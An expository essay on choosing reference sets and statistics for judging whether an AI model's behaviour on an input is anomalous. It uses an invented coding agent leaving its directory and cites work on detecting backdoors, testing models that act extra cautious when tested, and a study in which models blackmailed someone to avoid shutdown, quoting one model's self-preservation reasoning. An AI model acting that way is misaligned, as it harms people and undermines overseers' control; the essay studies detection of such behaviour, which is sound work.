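# Choosing reference sets for judging whether a model's behaviour on a given input is anomalous

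## What it means to call one output anomalous

An anomaly, or outlier, is an observation that stands out from those around it. Statisticians have long studied anomalies, and people who work with AI models now face a similar task when they want to know whether one output, or one stretch of a model's behaviour, is out of the ordinary. A developer might treat an odd output as the first sign of a fault, while a safety researcher might suspect that the model behaves differently on certain inputs. Both have to compare the output with something, and their choice of comparison can determine whether it looks ordinary or extreme.

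### The parts of the judgement

*Challenges in anomaly and change point detection* (Olteanu, Rossi and Yger, 2022) describes almost every anomaly detection method as following the same procedure. The analyst forms a picture of normal data, scores each observation by how badly it fits that picture, and picks a threshold above which a score counts as anomalous.

The case is the single output or behaviour, of one AI model on one input, that the analyst wants to judge. The reference set consists of the comparison cases or models that define what counts as normal for that judgement. The score is a number that the analyst computes in the same way for the case and for every comparison. A higher score means more unusual.

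In the invented example used throughout, a coding agent makes 9 tool calls outside its assigned directory while working on one task. A coding agent is a language model that works on software by issuing commands, and a tool call is a command, such as reading a file, that the surrounding software carries out for it. The case is the agent's behaviour on that task, and the score is 9. Judging whether 9 is a lot requires a comparison. The analyst could compare it with the agent's scores on other tasks, its scores on repeated attempts at this task, or other models' scores on this task, and these comparisons may give different answers. The analyst also chooses how to score the behaviour. Counting only the calls that changed a file, for example, might give a score of 0.

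A case is therefore anomalous only relative to a reference set, for a given score and threshold. Olteanu and colleagues show how much the judgement can depend on what is assumed to be normal. In their example, an instrument measures a quantity whose true value is 100, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the noise is Gaussian, a reading of 105 or more occurs about once in 3.5 million measurements. If it follows a Laplace distribution with the same variance, which has thicker tails, such a reading occurs more than once in 2,500.

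An engineer can sometimes write down a formula for the noise, but no comparable formula exists for what a language model normally does, so the analyst uses a reference set instead. This can take several forms. A trusted set is a set of inputs on which the analyst assumes, or has checked, that the model behaves normally. A reference model is another model run on the same input for comparison. A counterfactual model is a special kind of comparison that takes more resources, because it requires a version of the same model trained in the same way except for the one factor that the analyst suspects of causing the behaviour.

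### Ranks and error rates

The simplest way to place a case within a reference set is to rank it. The rank p-value is (1 + the number of comparisons scoring at least as high as the case) divided by (1 + the number of comparisons). The 1 added to each count is for the case itself. Suppose a case scores 6 and nine comparisons score 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 5 and 8. Only the 8 is at least as high as 6, so the rank p-value is (1 + 1)/(1 + 9) = 0.2.

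The rank p-value has its usual meaning only if a normal case and its comparisons are exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of their scores is equally likely. With nine comparisons, a normal case then has a one-in-ten chance of scoring above all of them, and at most a two-in-ten chance of a rank p-value of 0.2 or lower. The assumption fails if the case comes from a much harder task than the comparisons do, and a normal case may then rank highest most of the time. Even when the assumption holds, a p-value of 0.2 means that a normal case would rank this high at most 20% of the time, not that the case has a 20% chance of being normal.

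A contaminated reference set contains examples of the anomaly it is meant to help detect. If the comparison that scored 8 was itself an unnoticed anomaly, removing it lowers the rank p-value from 0.2 to 1/9, or about 0.11. Olteanu and colleagues note more generally that outliers in the data used to define what is normal look more normal than they are, and can also push up the scores of normal observations.

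To test how well a score and a threshold work together, the analyst needs cases already known to be normal or anomalous. The false-positive rate is the share of normal cases that a rule flags as anomalous, and the true-positive rate is the share of anomalous cases that it flags. Suppose three normal cases score 1, 3 and 6, and two anomalous cases score 4 and 9. A rule that flags every score of 5 or more catches one of the two anomalous cases, a true-positive rate of 1/2, and flags one of the three normal cases, a false-positive rate of 1/3.

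The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises the score's performance without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the probability that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The five test cases make six pairs of one anomalous and one normal case. The anomaly with a score of 9 scores higher than all three normal cases, and the anomaly with a score of 4 scores higher than two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

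Researchers like this measure because they don't have to choose a threshold. Olteanu and colleagues point out that practitioners usually need a decision, and with a ranked list, whoever reads it still has to choose where to stop. That person may stop when the staff run out of time. Olteanu and colleagues accept limited staff time as a legitimate reason but want people to state it openly.

### The reference class problem

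Choosing a comparison was a problem long before AI. In 1876 the logician John Venn observed that everything has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. His example was the chance that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, would live to sixty-one. Fifty-year-old Englishmen reach that age at one rate and people with tuberculosis at another, so the estimate for Smith depends on which class is used. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named this the problem of the reference class.

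Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, state the reference class problem formally. Let e be an individual and F a property that e may have. Let S₁ and S₂ be two classes that both contain e, neither of which is a subset of the other. The problem arises when Pr[F | S₁] ≠ Pr[F | S₂]. With finite data, we can estimate frequencies in reasonably large classes but not a probability for e alone. The axioms of probability are consistent with both numbers and do not favour either.

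Roth and Tolbert borrow an illustration from the philosopher Renée Bolinger. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid for admission. Ten of those present are former boy scouts, of whom 9 paid, and three are Canadians, of whom 2 paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former boy scout there. The probability that he failed to pay is .99 if he counts as a member of the crowd, .1 if he counts as a former scout and .33 if he counts as a Canadian. (Taken literally, the counts give Alfred away. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, only ten people paid, so somebody who paid must be both, and that can only be Alfred. With eleven paying guests the loophole closes and the three figures barely move.)

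Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. It often works. Roth and Tolbert recount how a woman at the Cosmos Club in Washington handed her coat check to the historian John Hope Franklin, a black member, and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were black and few of its members were, and she took him for an attendant. But every attendant wore a uniform, so a narrower class that took clothing into account was available to her and would have given the right answer.

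The rule has two problems. First, narrowing a class leaves less data. An insurer who insists that everyone in Alice's class be identical to Alice will find nobody else in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* notes that a class of size n can only produce frequencies in steps of 1/n, so a coin tossed once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias. Second, classes can conflict. In Alfred's case, the scouts and the Canadians overlap without either class containing the other, and there are no statistics for the overlap. According to the view that most people take from Reichenbach, no inference is then possible. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* argues that a reasonable and informative conclusion is often still available. If that is right, conflicting classes are less of a problem than Reichenbach's followers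 feared, though the analyst still has to choose between them in some cases.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem remains even if we reject the frequency theory of probability, which defines a probability as a proportion within a class. Those who take probabilities to be physical tendencies still have to specify the type of set-up that has the tendency. Those who take them to be degrees of belief can avoid the problem only by requiring nothing of a believer beyond obeying the axioms and updating consistently, which permits almost any belief. Once evidence has to constrain belief, the problem returns. Frank Ramsey, for instance, held that the best degree of belief that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome will generally equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are. But the toadstool also belongs to other classes, defined by its size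 and where it grows. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) agrees with Hájek and argues that the real difficulty is deciding which objective considerations ought to constrain belief.

Hájek's partial remedy is to treat conditional probability as basic, so that a thing has a probability only under a given description. John Smith then has a chance of reaching sixty-one as an Englishman, a chance as a consumptive and so on, but no single true chance. We no longer have to ask which number is the true one, but we still have to choose which to act on. Anyone who accepts that "anomalous" is a relation faces the same practical choice.

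One reply is that we can choose the class to suit our purpose. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, even denies that the reference class problem is a problem. On his account, every probability is the output of some method of prediction, and a method is useful on a set of events when it is calibrated there, meaning that its predicted probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. For example, a hundred predictions of 0.6 are calibrated if 60 of the events happen. Different methods are calibrated on different sets, so people should decide which set matters to them and pick a method they expect to be calibrated on it.

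The reply is good but incomplete. Checking whether the coding agent has changed since last month requires a different reference set from checking whether this particular task leads agents to leave their directories, so specifying the purpose removes much of the apparent arbitrariness. The single case remains a problem. Höltgen concedes that calibration is too much to hope for on a handful of grave decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer.

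Roth and Tolbert reach a similar limit with a different argument. When two predictive models disagree about many people, those people form a class, and data on that class will show that at least one of the models is wrong. Judging many cases therefore reduces the problem, but does not solve it for one particular individual. An analyst who monitors thousands of outputs can discover that a reference set was badly chosen, while one who has a single output and no plan to judge another mostly has to defend the choice by argument.

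Legal scholars have long faced this problem because courts decide single cases. *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* describes the worry that statistics can be manipulated if no principle favours one class over another, and proposes borrowing model selection methods from statistics. *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference* (2007) accepts that the problem is everywhere but argues that formal analysis is still possible, as long as people acknowledge that choosing the class takes judgement. The same approach seems right for AI outputs. Analysts should name the reference set and explain why they chose it, so that others can challenge their reasons.

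### Ordinary outputs with unusual causes

One definition that Olteanu and colleagues collect describes an outlier as an observation that "appears to deviate markedly from other members of the sample". Another describes it as an observation so deviant that it arouses the suspicion that a different mechanism produced it. The second definition differs from the first in treating the observation as evidence about its cause. An observation can deviate markedly even though the same mechanism produced it, and a different mechanism can produce an observation that resembles the rest of the sample.

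A normal process sometimes produces strange results. On the instrument with Gaussian noise, 0.13 per cent of measurements of a true value of 100 come out at 103 or above even when the instrument is working properly. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so an odd output may likewise be a rare draw from the model's ordinary behaviour.

A broken process can also produce results that look fine. Olteanu and colleagues mention a sensor that stops updating for a while and then recovers. Each value it reports in the meantime is valid, and the only sign of the fault is the run of identical values. A coding agent could similarly submit a correct, unremarkable fix that it had copied from a file of answers instead of working it out. No score computed from the fix alone will distinguish this case from honest ones. A score computed from the agent's commands might, and so might one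 computed from the model's internal activity, which is the approach used in mechanistic anomaly detection.

The analyst should decide early whether the suspicion concerns the output or its cause, because the score has to measure the right one. The 9 tool calls are part of the output, and a low rank p-value would be evidence that so many calls are rare in the chosen set. The analyst could not tell from it whether the agent made them because it was looking for something it should not have or because the project keeps a shared library in another folder.

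### Unusual does not mean wrong

An anomalous output can be the correct one. If a model attempts a hard problem ten times and gives the same wrong answer nine times and the correct answer once, the correct answer is the outlier. Similarly, if 990 of the 1,000 people at a rodeo had not paid, a detector of unusual guests would pick out the ten who had.

A behaviour can be common and still be unacceptable. Suppose every coding agent in a reference set opened a file of passwords on every task. Another agent that did the same would get a high rank p-value and look normal, and the analyst would have learned that the problem is widespread. No reference set can fix this, because it only contains information about how often behaviours occur. To judge whether a behaviour is acceptable, the analyst needs a separate standard, such as the correct answer or the terms on which the agent got access.

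The agent's instructions would be the standard for judging whether the 9 tool calls were permissible. If the instructions forbade the agent to leave the directory, a single call outside it was a violation, however many such calls other agents make. If the instructions only named the directory as the place to save results, all 9 calls may have been permissible, though they could still be the agent's most unusual behaviour that year.

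## Choosing between other inputs, repeated runs and other models

Before collecting comparisons, the analyst has to decide whether they should share the case's model, its input or both. A factor that the case shares with every comparison cannot explain why the case stands out. If the analyst compares the 9 tool calls only with the same agent's behaviour on other tasks, a low rank p-value cannot be due to a habit that the agent has on every task. The same kind of comparison will also make an agent that always goes outside its directory look normal.

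### What each comparison can separate

Keeping the model fixed and varying the input shows whether the behaviour is rare for that model. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) flag outputs that a trusted set cannot explain. They make many small random changes to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and record how well each altered model predicts the original output. The likelihood of an ordinary output tends to rise and fall with the likelihoods of outputs in the trusted set. This link is weaker for outputs caused by a backdoor, a hidden response that someone has trained into the model and tied to a trigger. On language models, the method reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 across several types of backdoor. In preliminary tests, it also picked out images unlike those the model was trained on. Detecting such images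 is useful, but it shows the limit of comparing with other inputs, since a case may stand out only because its input is unusual.

When the same model is rerun on the same input, its responses differ only by chance, mainly through the random choice of words. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) treats a single response as one draw from a distribution and estimates that distribution by running the task many times under fixed conditions. Reruns therefore show whether a response was rare for that model and input. If the behaviour recurs, reruns can't show whether the model or the input is responsible, since neither has changed.

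The share of variation due to chance depends on the model. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found intraclass correlations from 0.59 to 0.95 across models on a code benchmark. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in scores that lies between tasks, so reruns of the same task accounted for between 5% and 41%. For agents, the share may also depend on the score used. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) hypothesizes that an agent repeats its sequence of tools more consistently than the arguments it passes to them. A file's location is an argument, so if the hypothesis is right, a count of calls outside the directory may vary more from run to run than a count of file reads.

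The analyst can also keep the model the same and change one feature of the input. This tests whether that feature causes the behaviour, provided the edit changes nothing else. It cannot show whether other models would react the same way. There is also no neutral list of edits to try. *Propensity Inference* (2026), which varied features of an environment to learn what leads language models to unsanctioned behaviour, points out that even giving every option equal weight depends on which options the researchers chose to build. An average over all the altered versions is therefore hard to interpret, so it is better to compare the original with one version at a time.

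Running other models on the same input shows whether the input tends to produce the behaviour across models. If only this model shows it, the analyst still doesn't know whether it does so on other inputs too or only on this one. If other models also show it, they may share a fault. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often.

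Comparing a model with an earlier checkpoint, a copy saved before some training or an update, shows whether the behaviour is new. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, using an endpoint, the address at which a company makes a model available. The endpoint's answers to 33.6% of the questions in a truthfulness test disagreed with those it had given two months earlier, compared with the 2.0% they expected from resampling. They concluded that the behaviour available under the same model name had changed, but they could not tell whether the company had replaced the weights or changed the software that runs them.

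A single checkpoint can also be a misleading baseline, so it is safer to use several. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a stretch of training in which a language model's preference between two names drops below chance, and the drop recurs across independently varied training runs. If a later model were compared only with a checkpoint from that stretch, its behaviour would seem to have changed when it had only left a temporary phase.

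### The 9 tool calls against four reference sets

Suppose the analyst compares the coding agent's 9 calls with four reference sets.

| Reference set | Comparisons | Scoring 9 or more | Rank p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same agent, other tasks | 999 | 6 | 0.007 |
| Same agent, other tasks that need software installed | 39 | 5 | 0.15 |
| Same agent, same task, rerun | 19 | 11 | 0.60 |
| Other models, same task, one run each | 4 | 0 | 0.20 |

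The four p-values are consistent with each other. The 0.007 supports the claim that this agent rarely makes so many calls outside its directory. The 0.15 weakens the suspicion that something is wrong, because installing software often requires files outside that directory, and the agent quite often scores this high when it has to install software.

More than half of the reruns reached 9, so the original result was not a fluke, and the agent reliably behaves this way on this task. The p-value of 0.60 doesn't show that the behaviour is harmless. If a phrase in the task description were triggering a backdoor, the agent would leave its directory in most reruns, and the p-value would be just as high.

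None of the four other models made 9 such calls, which is weak evidence that the cause involves this agent. The p-value of 0.20 is the lowest that four comparisons can give. Even with a hundred models, the analyst would not know whether this agent makes more outside calls on every task or only on this one.

### Separating the model from the input

Answering that question requires scores for several models on several inputs. Suppose this agent and the four other models all attempt the same 1,000 tasks, and the analyst averages the numbers of outside calls. For this agent on this task, the analyst averages the 19 reruns and leaves out the original run, because it was noticed for its high count.

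| | This task | All tasks |
|---|---|---|
| This agent | 9 | 3 |
| All five models | 4 | 2 |

The grand mean is 2. The agent averages 3, which is 1 more than models in general, and the task averages 4, which is 2 more than tasks in general. If these two effects simply added up, we would expect 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 calls. In general:

expected value = model mean + input mean − grand mean

The anomaly of this model on this input is the remainder, here 9 − 5 = 4, which statisticians call an interaction. It excludes the agent's general tendency to leave its directory and the task's tendency to make models in general do so.

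Removing these tendencies can make a large difference. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had seven models score the same texts for several qualities and split the variance into differences between texts, differences between models and a remainder. Differences between texts accounted for only 13% of the variance in scores for integrity and 4% in a measure of how specific the texts were. Almost all the rest came from models scoring higher or lower on all texts, or differing in how they scored particular texts. An analyst who compared raw scores between those models could easily mistake a model that generally gives high scores for one that scored a particular text unusually.

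Whether a remainder of 4 is large depends on two kinds of spread, one of which is the noise between reruns. Suppose single runs of this task have a standard deviation of 3 for every model. The mean of 19 reruns then has a standard error of 3/√19, or about 0.7. The other four models ran only once each, and their noise in the input mean raises the standard error of the remainder to about 1.3. A remainder of 4 is about three times that, so it is probably real.

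A real remainder can still be ordinary, because models differ in which tasks are difficult for them and how they work. The analyst should also compare the 4 with the remainders for other pairs of models and tasks. A remainder of 4 is extreme if those have a standard deviation of 1, but ordinary if their standard deviation is 3. This comparison requires repeated runs for the other pairs too. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which uses three runs per pair, explains that a design with only one cannot separate the interaction from the noise.

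The calculation has two weaknesses. First, the case is part of its own baseline, so the 9 raises the mean for this task. With five models, this makes the anomaly look about a fifth smaller. Without the case, the other four models average 2.75 calls on this task and 1.75 overall, so the task adds only 1. The expected value for the agent is then 3 + 1 = 4, and the remainder grows to 5. Second, the formula assumes that the effects add, but multiplying them is often more natural for counts. The agent makes 1.5 times as many outside calls as the average model, and the task produces twice as many as the average task, so the expected value becomes 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6. Before looking at the case, the analyst should check whether adding or multiplying fits the other pairs better, and use that method.

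### Person-fit statistics

Educational testing uses the same layout, with examinees instead of models and questions instead of inputs. Item response theory assigns each examinee an ability and each question a difficulty, and uses them to predict the probability of a correct answer. *TopicResponse* (2016) gives the standardised residual for a single answer, which is the observed result minus the expected one, divided by the standard deviation. If an examinee has a 0.9 chance of answering correctly and gets the question wrong, the residual is (0 − 0.9)/√(0.9 × 0.1) = −3.

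A person-fit statistic combines all of an examinee's answers to see whether the whole pattern is plausible for someone of that ability. The best known is the standardised log-likelihood, l_z. Let Xᵢ be 1 if the answer to question i is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let Pᵢ be the predicted probability of a correct answer. The log-likelihood of the pattern is

l = Σ [Xᵢ log Pᵢ + (1 − Xᵢ) log(1 − Pᵢ)]

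and l_z is l minus its expected value, divided by its standard deviation. Consider a test with two easy questions (P = 0.9) and two hard ones (P = 0.1). An examinee who answers only the easy questions correctly has an l_z of about 0.7. One who answers only the hard questions correctly has an l_z of −6. Both score two out of four, but the second pattern is very unlikely and might mean that the examinee had seen the hard questions beforehand. Since low values are the suspicious ones here, an analyst would reverse the sign before using l_z as a score.

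The statistic works less well on short tests. People used to compare l_z with a standard normal distribution, but Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, explains why this is wrong when ability is estimated from the same answers. The estimate partly adapts to the answers, so l_z varies less than the normal distribution implies, and the usual cutoffs flag too few people. The standard correction becomes exact only as tests get very long. In Sinharay's simulations, a common corrected version that should have flagged 1% of normal examinees flagged 1.7% on 12-question tests and 1.3% on 72-question tests. Sinharay's simpler version reduced the 12-question rate to 1.2%. For investigations of cheating, Sinharay recommends combining such statistics with evidence such as seating charts and interviews rather than relying on them alone.

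A handful of answers contains little information, and a better correction doesn't add any. Braeken and van Laar (2025), in *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion*, study questionnaires with only eight questions, where typical and careless respondents are hard to tell apart. They also note that analysts usually estimate what is typical from data that include careless respondents, which contaminates the reference set. Their remedy is to fit a model that allows for a second group who answer at random.

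Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied l_z to language models, using 196 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and treating a model's tendency to refuse as its ability. They set the cutoff at −0.87, so that 10% of 171 ordinary models scored below it. A standard normal distribution would have put the cutoff at about −1.28 and flagged fewer models. They then told models that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible. l_z flagged 90% of about 30 runs when the extra caution applied only to the model's weakest category of harm, 97% when it applied only to requests with a trigger phrase, and 35% when it applied to every request.

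The figure is low because a model that is more cautious on every request looks like an ordinary model with a higher tendency to refuse, and the remainder excludes that kind of general shift. Comparing each model with its own earlier estimate caught 84% of these runs, and the two tests together caught between 94% and 97% of runs of every type. An analyst who suspects a change that affects every request should therefore look at the model mean as well as the remainder.

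### Resampling from a point in the run

Reruns can also start partway through a run. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this with models that write out their reasoning before acting. In one experiment, four models played an assistant that could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. For each model, the researchers took 20 runs that ended in blackmail, cut the reasoning off before a given sentence and generated 100 new continuations. They then compared the outcomes when the model wrote something different with the outcomes when the original sentence stayed in place. If the two distributions are nearly the same, the sentence made little difference.

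A model may drop an idea and return to it a few sentences later, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the reasoning altogether. Sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on whether the models chose blackmail, while sentences that laid out a plan had more. Someone reading only one run could easily have concluded the opposite, since the models wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations".

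The analyst could use the same method to find where the coding agent's behaviour begins. Suppose 11 of 19 full reruns reach 9 outside calls, but 95 of 100 continuations do so when they start just after the agent has read the project's installation guide. Reading the guide, or something the agent did before it, would then have made the behaviour much more likely. Restarting just before the agent opens the guide would help show which.

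### Altering the input

The analyst has to change an input to learn which part of it matters. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this process. The system collects 30 responses from a model to each of tens of thousands of prompts, and a second model searches them for unexpected behaviour. An agent then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, collects new responses after each one and measures how the rate of the behaviour changes. A separate model judges whether the experiments support the proposed explanation.

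The language model Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a script with a function called randomNum, whose two parameters were named max and min but did not act as a maximum and a minimum. Gemma described the range of results incorrectly in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the parameters to a and b, without changing the arithmetic, reduced the error to 1 of 30. This showed that the error depended on the names, whereas reruns of the original prompt would only have shown that it was typical.

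Some behaviours change after almost any edit. Karvonen and colleagues mention a story whose heroine changes from Sarah to Anna when the prompt is slightly reworded. For their test questions, they counted an edit as changing the behaviour only if it moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect only if it moved the rate by at most 15. They also filtered out edits that changed several things at once. An analyst with a single case can guard against this problem by also testing a few edits that should make no difference. If rewording an irrelevant sentence reduces the agent's outside calls as much as removing the installation step does, the analyst has not shown that the installation step matters.

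### From suspected cause to comparison

The analyst should begin by writing down the suspected cause and then rerun the case, because every other comparison has to be judged against the variation between runs. After that, the choice depends on the suspicion:

- **Chance:** the reruns are enough. If the behaviour rarely returns, the original output was probably a rare draw, though a rare draw can still be harmful.
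- **A feature of the input:** change only that feature and run both versions repeatedly.
- **The task as a whole:** run other models on the same input.
- **A general habit of the model:** compare its mean over many inputs with the means of other models on the same inputs.
- **This model's reaction to this input:** calculate the remainder from the two-way table and compare it with the remainders for other pairs.
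- **A recent update:** run several earlier checkpoints on the same input, more than once each.
- **Something in the training:** use a counterfactual model if one is available.

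## Deciding which cases are similar enough to compare

The coding agent's 9 calls had a rank p-value of 0.007 among all its other tasks and 0.15 among the 39 that need software installed. Every comparison needs a rule for which cases are of the same kind, and mistakes in applying the rule affect the verdict. The agent made 9 or more calls on only one of the 960 tasks that need no installation, so if the analyst wrongly puts the case in that group, the rank p-value falls to 2/961, or about 0.002.

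### Contextual and behavioural variables

Song, Wu and colleagues (2007), in *Conditional Anomaly Detection*, were responding to the problem that people stop using detection software that reports too many unremarkable cases. They have the user divide the variables into contextual and behavioural ones. Contextual variables describe circumstances that affect what is normal, but an unusual value in one is not itself a reason for suspicion. Behavioural variables are those in which a deviation counts as an anomaly. Bindini, Perini and colleagues (2025), in *Dealing with Uncertainty in Contextual Anomaly Detection*, give the example of a doctor who measures a patient's aorta. Its normal width depends on age, sex, height and weight, and the doctor wants to know whether it is too wide for this patient, not whether the patient is unusually short. For the coding agent, the need to install software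 and the size of the project are contextual, and the number of calls outside the directory is behavioural.

In *Wisdom of the Contexts*, Calikus, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2021) define a case's reference group as the cases that resemble it in the contextual variables. The anomaly score measures how far the case deviates from that group in the behavioural variables. In *Explainable Contextual Anomaly Detection using Quantile Regression Forests*, Li and van Leeuwen (2023) let the analyst use only contextual values to choose the group and only behavioural values to compute the score. They add that this split is pointless if behaviour does not depend on context, and that the analyst can then drop the contextual variables.

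Methods that treat all variables alike tend to flag rare circumstances as well as odd behaviour. Bindini and colleagues compared such methods with contextual ones, which judge behaviour relative to its context, on five public datasets. They planted anomalies by shifting the behavioural variable and leaving the context unchanged. On data about concrete mixtures, a simple contextual score reached an AUROC of 0.86, while three methods that ignore context reached between 0.49 and 0.74. But on three of the datasets, at least one method that ignores context beat an established contextual one. The test favours contextual methods, because every planted anomaly deviates from what its context predicts.

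Whether a variable counts as context or behaviour depends on the suspected anomaly. Calikus and colleagues describe a heating system in which high heat use in summer is suspicious, so heat use is the behaviour and outdoor temperature is the context. A broken valve pushes too much hot water through the pipes, and an engineer finds it by comparing the flow with that of other systems that use as much heat. In that case, flow is the behaviour and heat use is the context.

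When nobody knows which variables matter, one method tries many contexts and asks an expert to label a limited number of cases. Each context gets a weight of ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is its error rate on the labelled cases, so a context with an error rate of one half gets a weight of 0. An analyst with one case and no labels has to rely on knowledge of the task instead.

### Broad and narrow groups

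A broad reference set mixes unlike cases. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) examines how to find which sensor is responsible for a fault in a monitored system. Comparing the fault with randomly drawn normal periods, which mixed different operating states, wrongly implicated several sensors. Comparing it with normal periods in which the unaffected sensors had similar readings identified the responsible sensor more clearly.

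A narrow reference group leaves few cases to compare against. Li and van Leeuwen illustrate their method with fictional weather records in which Leiden has 69 mm of rain, while nearby Amsterdam and Rotterdam have 55 mm and 60 mm in the same season. Leiden is the wettest of the three, but with only two cases for comparison, its rank p-value cannot fall below 1/3.

The coding agent shows both problems. Six of the 999 other tasks scored 9 or more, a rate of 0.6%. Five of those six are among the 39 installation tasks, where the rate is 12.8%. Comparing against all 999 tasks therefore makes 9 calls look much rarer than they are for installation tasks. But five is a small count, and if two runs had gone differently, the installation rate could have been 7.7% or 17.9%.

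Partial pooling is a compromise that shrinks the group's rate towards the overall rate:

pooled rate = (k + m × overall rate) / (n + m)

Here n is the number of cases in the group, and k is the number that score at least as high as the case being judged. The prior weight, m, is the number of imaginary cases the analyst adds to the group, assuming they score that high at the overall rate. With m = 20, the pooled rate is (5 + 20 × 0.006)/(39 + 20), or about 8.7%. With m = 200, it is about 2.6%.

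The analyst can estimate m from many groups, because the more their true rates differ, the less any one group should borrow from the rest. If the true rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions for proportions, then

m = μ(1 − μ)/V − 1

where μ is the overall rate and V is the variance of the true rates. To estimate V, the analyst takes the variance of the observed rates and subtracts the part due to chance, which is about μ(1 − μ)/n for groups of n cases.

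Suppose the 999 tasks are the 39 installation tasks and 24 other groups of 40, one of which contains the sixth high score. The observed rates have a variance of about 0.00067. Chance accounts for about 0.00015 of it, which leaves about 0.00052 for V, so m is about 10 and the pooled rate is about 10%. A weight of 200 would be right only if the true rates typically differed from the average by about half a percentage point. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on six high scores. The analyst could get a more reliable one by adding tasks from earlier months or by counting all runs with, say, 5 or more outside calls.

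A rate estimated by partial pooling lacks the guarantee that comes with a rank p-value. If installation tasks really are different from other tasks, using data from those other tasks biases the result towards calling the case anomalous.

### When a subgroup needs its own range

Clinical laboratories make a similar choice when they decide whether, say, men and women need separate normal ranges for a blood test. In 1990 Eugene Harris and James Boyd proposed criteria that laboratories still use. For two subgroups with means x̄₁ and x̄₂, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and sizes n₁ and n₂, calculate

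z = |x̄₁ − x̄₂| / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

z* = 3 × √((n₁ + n₂)/240)

The subgroups need separate ranges if z is greater than z*, or if the larger standard deviation is more than 1.5 times the smaller.

With a fixed cutoff, even a trivial difference would justify separate ranges once the laboratory had tested enough people. Because z* grows with the sample size, the criterion in effect requires a minimum difference. For subgroups of equal size and spread, the means must differ by about 0.39 standard deviations. At that difference, if the results are normally distributed, an upper limit set to exclude 2.5% of everyone excludes about 3.6% of one subgroup and 1.4% of the other.

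Suppose the agent averages 5.4 outside calls on the 39 installation tasks, with a standard deviation of 3.2, and 2.9 calls on the other 960 tasks, with a standard deviation of 2. Then z is 4.8 and z* is 6.1, so the difference in means does not justify a separate range. The installation tasks get one anyway because the standard deviations differ by a factor of 1.6. The result for the means is odd, since the gap of 2.5 calls is larger than the standard deviation for the other 960 tasks. It occurs because z* depends on all 999 cases, while the precision of z depends mostly on the 39. When groups are this unequal in size, or when counts are too skewed for means and standard deviations to describe them well, the analyst should check how often a common threshold flags each group. Here, a threshold of 9 calls flags 12.8% of the installation tasks and 0.1% of the rest.

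### A separate threshold for each group

Conformal prediction methods use ranks to give guarantees about error rates. In the Mondrian version, the analyst calculates a case's rank p-value only from comparisons in its own group, and flags the case if the p-value is at most α, the false-positive rate they are willing to accept. Each group therefore has its own threshold. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) proves that this rule flags at most a share α of normal cases in every group, provided that those cases are exchangeable with the group's comparisons.

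Using a single threshold for all examples guarantees only the average error rate. *libconform v0.1.0* (2019) describes a test where a predictor meant to err on 5% of examples did so overall but erred on 11.7% of the examples labelled "5".

The rule is slightly more cautious than intended when groups are small. The groups in the survey data ranged from 32 to 355 cases. At a target of 10%, the rule allows a false-positive rate of 3/33, or 9.1%, in the smallest group and 35/356, or 9.8%, in the largest. At a target of 1%, the rule cannot flag anything in a group with fewer than 99 comparison cases.

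One option is to merge similar groups. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) clusters groups whose scores have similar distributions and sets one threshold per cluster. Groups it cannot place in a cluster get the threshold for the whole dataset. The guarantee for each group holds only if its scores are exchangeable with those of the other groups in its cluster. Splitting groups more finely also has a limit. *pintervals* (2026), a paper on a software package for prediction intervals, notes that conformal prediction cannot give an exact guarantee for a single input value.

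### Nearest neighbours and local density

Sorting cases into fixed groups can separate similar cases and put dissimilar ones together. For example, a task that needs one small package may have more in common with an ordinary task than with one that requires building a database from source. Li and van Leeuwen avoid this by giving each case its own reference group, made up of the k cases nearest to it in the contextual variables. They measure nearness with Gower's distance, which averages the differences across those variables. A numerical difference is divided by that variable's range, and a difference in category counts as 1.

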